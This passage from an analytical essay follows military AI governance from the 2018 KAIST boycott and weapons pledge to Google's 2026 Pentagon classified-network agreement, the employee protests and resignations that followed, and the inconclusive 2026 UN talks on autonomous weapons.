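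Work by Matthijs Maas, a researcher on the governance of new technologies, gives a reason to doubt that Shin's promise was enough, even if KAIST kept it. In a 2019 article on arms control for military AI, Maas drew on the history of nuclear weapons to conclude that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions adopt them, and that organised communities of experts can help to start arms control. But he also argued that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise from the ordinary working of complex systems. He therefore considered assurances of "meaningful human control" to be "largely inadequate". Shin's promise was this kind of assurance, and a person with the authority to stop a weapon may still be unable to foresee or prevent its failure.

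Belfield cited Maas among those who doubted that the experts on military AI were coherent enough to repeat what their predecessors had done for the 1972 treaty. Belfield conceded that the AI experts had not secured a ban or stopped military research, but replied that they had put autonomous weapons firmly on the international agenda.

Kerstin Vignard, who worked on disarmament at the UN, argued in *Manifestos and open letters* (2018) that scientists who issue warnings "from afar" risk having governments dismiss them as campaigners. The essay appeared less than three weeks after the boycott ended but does not discuss it. Few delegations to the CCW talks included technical experts, and few scientists came to observe, although the meetings were unusually open to them. Vignard wanted researchers to attend and governments to put them on their delegations. Her historical comparison was the Russell-Einstein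 Manifesto of 1955, in which eleven prominent scientists and thinkers warned of nuclear war. In her account, it led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists and officials could talk in depth, but many would say its effect on disarmament was limited.

Her criticism applies only partly to the boycott, which, unlike an ordinary open letter, threatened consequences if KAIST refused. It applies better to Walsh's hope of adding urgency to the UN talks, because a promise from one university gave diplomats no new technical knowledge. Letters can sometimes influence politicians, however. PAX credits one by 116 Belgian scientists, released in December 2017 on the day of the Belgian parliament's first hearing on autonomous weapons, with helping to secure a unanimous resolution for a ban the following July. Those scientists were addressing their own legislators, who were already considering the question.

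### A longer boycott: Tel Aviv University

The academic boycott of Israel makes larger demands than the KAIST boycott did. Palestinian academics and intellectuals called for it in 2004, and its supporters object, among other things, to Israeli universities' work with the military and the arms industry. *Tel Aviv University bemoans boycotts* (2026), an article in +972 Magazine, argues that the university's ties to the arms industry are not politically neutral, because Israel has long used the industry's products in the surveillance, expulsion and mass killing of Palestinians. In late October 2026 the university's president announced that a former head of the technology division of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, would become vice president for industry relations. In early December the university and the Defence Ministry held a defence technology conference, with autonomous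 systems and "AI-Driven Warfare" on the programme.

Israel's president, Isaac Herzog, defended such work in a speech at the conference. He said Israeli innovation had "saved countless lives", especially since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that Israel had to stay at the forefront of AI and autonomous systems to survive.

Both sides of the KAIST dispute said they opposed autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, but they disagreed about what the centre was doing. In Tel Aviv the university's military ties are public and people disagree about whether they are right, so a denial like Shin's would not resolve the dispute. The boycott of Israel also seeks an end to the occupation of Palestinian territory, which no university president can grant. A boycott with such demands has to apply far more pressure for far longer, and Arkin's objection gets stronger with each year that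 it affects academics who have no part in weapons research or who oppose their government's policy.

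## Did the commitments of 2018 last?

Google gave up its commitment. In February 2025 it removed the weapons clause from its AI principles, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for any lawful purpose. It is harder to tell whether KAIST and the signatories of the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge kept their promises, because they gave outsiders no way to check.

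### KAIST and Hanwha after the promise

Shin's assurance was only a public statement, so a later president of KAIST could drop it without breaching a contract. Hanwha had promised nothing and could use the results of joint research in a weapon.

The two organisations continued to work together. Their researchers' 2020 paper on unmanned submarines is not evidence of a breach, since survey vessels need navigation as much as armed ones do. But it is relevant to Walsh's unanswered question about controlling a submarine that is out of contact, because a submarine in that situation must navigate without external signals.

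It is uncertain whether KAIST has kept its promise. To check, outsiders would have to know which systems use its research on command and object tracking, and how much control the operators have over each attack. They would depend on KAIST, Hanwha or the South Korean military to disclose a breach.

### Google's new principles

On 4 February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance that it had adopted after the Maven protests. Demis Hassabis, head of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. Google pointed to global competition in AI and called for companies and governments to cooperate on AI for national security, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

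In a later interview, Hassabis said that the world had become "a much more dangerous place" and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that Google had always required the benefits of its work to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind over the Pentagon agreement, rejects this in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He writes that a principle is something you commit to in advance so that you cannot talk yourself out of it later.

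Hassabis was right that Google already weighed benefits against risks in 2018, but it did so for technologies likely to cause overall harm. The clause on weapons was a prohibition with no exception for benefits. The new principles replaced it with a judgement that Google makes case by case.

### The agreement on classified networks

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up the US military's use of AI. According to Turner, it gave AI contractors until 8 July to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, insisted on keeping its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In a statement refusing the demand, Anthropic said Hegseth's department had threatened to stop using its products, label it a "supply chain risk", and force it to comply under the Defense Production Act. According to Human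 Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Hegseth ordered the "supply chain risk" label on 27 February and quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

The press reported on 27 April that Google had signed too. On 1 May the Department of War (as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department) named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks. The others were Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX.

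Google's agreement allows the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks. The parties also agree that the military "should not" use the system for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons unless people exercise "appropriate" oversight and control. The BBC described this as a limit on such uses, according to EconoTimes, while Turner considers the words "should not" non-binding. The rest of the agreement supports Turner's reading, because it gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

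The word "lawful" may not add much protection either. Human Rights Watch reports that Hegseth's January strategy apparently dropped a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use policies, and that employees have channels to raise concerns. The current principles still include human oversight, testing, safeguards and respect for international law and human rights. Managers also assured staff that Google was only giving the military access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms, which they called "a responsible approach to supporting national security".

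Turner doubts that Google can apply its policies once the military has the AI. He guesses that it runs on servers with no connection back to Google, so the company cannot see what users ask it. Google has at least sold such a product. In May 2025 it said that customers could use its Gemini models at the Top Secret level, and that the Defense Department had authorised its "air-gapped" equipment (cut off from outside networks) for classified work. A review before signing cannot assess uses that the military chooses afterwards.

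But the reviews sometimes stop a project. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been successful. Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, reported that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, though Google officially attributed it to a lack of "resourcing".

### What the employees tried

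Turner began his campaign in January 2026 to stop Google from selling services to US immigration enforcement, and it grew when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies. He thought losing a hundred research engineers would barely affect Google, but that the company needed to keep certain researchers. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge.

In late February about 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed their red lines. In March, Dean and other Google researchers signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner then met Dean for lunch and proposed that he lead a body to review military contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea.

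Turner had also written a 25-page framework for such contracts. It required human control over each use of force and prohibited using AI to profile people who were not already under investigation. A neutral auditor would check compliance. The review body could not block a contract, but Google would have to tell its AI staff, in a yearly report, when management had overruled it. Turner was asking for much more than the KAIST boycotters had. In April he offered the framework to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They never gave him an assessment.

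Just before the deal became public, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified AI contracts. Turner signed it, although he thought this was the wrong place to draw the line. He learned from a group chat at 11.45 at night that Google had signed the deal.

The employees did make the Pentagon more cautious. In March the New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Project Maven in 2018. The researchers' support for Anthropic had added to these officials' fear that Google might back out again. The Maven protest still affected Google's reputation eight years later, but not enough to prevent the agreement.

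Several people then left. Turner's last day was 9 June. Three days later, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported the resignation of a Google director, whom Turner identifies as René Mayrhofer of Android platform security. Two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori had stopped working the day after the deal became known, using sick leave and holiday, and that she also objected to Google's cloud and AI contract with Israel. The BBC reported that others had left or were about to, but gave no total. Some staff organised instead. DeepMind employees in the UK voted in May to unionise over military contracts, Fortune reported.

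### Trust or rules?

Turner thinks the campaign failed because it depended on a few well-placed people acting against their own interests. He believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, but infers from the lack of any binding restriction in the agreement that Dean probably never made the threat. The inference is weak, since Pichai might have preferred losing Dean to fighting the Pentagon.

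Turner concludes more broadly that society "cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm". In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he calls for binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually for legislation. He says Kirsch independently came to the same view in the essay "Trust is not Governance". Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was neither meaningful nor sufficient for the safe use of AI in military and classified settings.

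Hassabis had once wanted such rules. By his account, the agreement to sell DeepMind to Google in 2014 barred the use of its technology for military or intelligence purposes. He later tried and failed to give DeepMind a more independent legal structure. He told his biographer that a governance board would probably fail when a decision mattered, and that limits set years in advance would probably be in the wrong places. He decided he could do more by earning Google's trust and being present when it made decisions.

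Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. The Pentagon agreement supports his point, since whatever influence Hassabis had did not produce a binding limit. But Hassabis's doubt about boards also applies to Turner's framework, whose review body could only advise and would have needed a chief scientist willing to set it up.

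### Turner's appeal to Bengio and Russell

Turner also asked two signatories of the KAIST letter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, for help. By his account, he approached them in Paris in late February, at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee Russell chairs. Anthropic then had two days left to answer the Pentagon. Bengio asked Turner to email him, but Bengio's office later declined to make a statement and gave no reason.

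According to Turner, Russell agreed to seek a statement from the association. On stage he called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" and said the association would try to poll its members if there was time. He did not urge Google and OpenAI to refuse as well, saying this seemed to be "up to them". The audience supported a statement almost unanimously in a show of hands, but the association did not poll its members or issue a statement.

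This account does not include Russell's or Bengio's own explanations. According to Turner, the association's interim director, Mark Nitzberg, said that it needed more time, was unsure which principle to cite, and saw "pros and cons" in joining the news about Anthropic. Nitzberg later said a statement was no longer necessary because Anthropic had made its own. Lack of time is a fair reason for missing a two-day deadline, but Google did not sign for another two months. Turner says he kept writing to Nitzberg throughout those months to ask for private introductions to decision-makers at Google, and received none. He paraphrases most private conversations and warns readers that they cannot verify his descriptions.

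Neither man had abandoned the cause, since both had signed an international call in September 2025 for "red lines" on AI that named lethal autonomous weapons. Geoffrey Hinton, another KAIST signatory, had signed it too. Turner complains that the two men supported the principle but stayed out of a dispute with a particular government. Max Tegmark, who had announced the 2018 pledge, was more outspoken. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), published on the day of the deadline, he commended Anthropic and urged lawmakers to write its red lines into law.

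### Did signatories break the weapons pledge?

By 2026 the pledge had 5,218 individual signatures, more than twice as many as at its launch. It covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so a signatory can help the Pentagon with logistics or intelligence analysis without breaking it.

Google DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation, and its models are part of what Google now supplies to the military. Google never signed, but that is a weak defence for DeepMind, which develops the models for its parent company. To Turner, building AI for a military that wants autonomous weapons, under a contract that does not exclude them, looks very much like supporting their development. He acknowledges the counterargument that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it. The pledge does not define "support", so both interpretations are possible.

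DeepMind would clearly breach the pledge if it knowingly adapted a model to select and attack people without human control, but Turner does not allege this. His evidence shows that DeepMind's models are now in a setting where its researchers could not tell whether they were contributing to such a weapon. A laboratory that took the pledge seriously would have wanted a binding exclusion and a way to check compliance.

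Elon Musk, another prominent signatory, is in a similar position. His company SpaceX is one of the eight that agreed to supply AI for classified networks. Signing has not kept him out of military AI, though the agreement alone does not show that he has broken the pledge.

Turner thinks that signatories who stay at Google should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold to it, or leave. Dean left in August to found a company with colleagues. Turner welcomed the departure as honouring the pledge, but he found no public sign that the Pentagon deal was the reason for it.

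### The UN talks of 2026

The pledge also called on governments to pass laws against these weapons. In April 2018, 22 states supported a pre-emptive ban. By the middle of the CCW Review Conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Many more governments now want international law on these weapons, though the two figures are not quite comparable because a binding instrument could regulate some of the weapons instead of banning them all.

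In September, a group of government experts that had worked on the question since 2023 reached consensus on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026). The Review Conference, held from 16 to 20 November, had this text to build on and had to decide what to do next.

In Geneva, the 128 member states agreed to continue talks on autonomous weapons but could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the text and left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

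Tegmark called the result an "empty agreement" and blamed the consensus rule. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he urged the majority to take the issue to another forum. They could probably agree on a treaty faster there, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out, which would probably include some of the main producers.

### Why were the protests of 2026 weaker?

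Belfield attributed much of the success of earlier AI activism to the scarcity of specialists and a cohesive community willing to act together. If these conditions were enough, their loss should explain why Google's employees lost in 2026 after winning in 2018.

The best specialists are still scarce. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who was leaving again by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Pichai also held several meetings to try to keep Dean and his colleagues. But this scarcity gives a few top specialists much more bargaining power than the hundreds who sign letters. Turner chose to rely on one person partly because a company can break up a larger group by offering some members generous bonuses to stay.

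Cohesion has declined more clearly, at least in action. More than 600 employees signed the 2026 letter, compared with over 4,000 for the Maven letter, although the Maven campaign had months to collect signatures. The 2026 signers also disagreed about whether to refuse all classified work or only certain uses. Reis had already observed in 2025 that AI workers seemed to be resisting less. Yet the show of hands in Paris and the brief that competitors' employees signed in support of Anthropic suggest that many in the field still share the old view, though they have become less willing or less able to make their employers act on it.

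Changes outside the companies matter at least as much. Google cited international competition when it dropped the weapons clause, and rivalry with China gives the US government a strong reason to want the best AI for its forces. In its 2025 security strategy, the Trump administration promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 probably also made military work more acceptable to people who want to defend democracies. Hassabis's remarks about a more dangerous world fit this explanation, but he did not mention Ukraine in that answer.

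These reasons can explain why Google wanted to work with the military, but not why it accepted such weak limits. Turner points out that a company could believe in arming democracies and still refuse particular uses.

Government pressure explains the weak limits better. In 2018 Google could leave Maven and lose a contract, but by April 2026 it had seen the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from military contractors. A judge later called that "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", but Google could not count on winning in court. It also had antitrust cases and many government contracts to consider. Pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because Google had dropped its weapons clause a year before the ultimatum to Anthropic. Hinton speculated in April 2025 that the company already feared mistreatment by the new administration, but said he had no inside information.

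The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers. Emil Michael, who heads its research and engineering, said it would "never again" rely on a single AI provider. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework and that Musk's AI company xAI would have supplied its models anyway. So Google's refusal would not have kept AI out of classified networks. Turner still thinks a refusal would have encouraged other companies to resist, because Anthropic would no longer have been alone.
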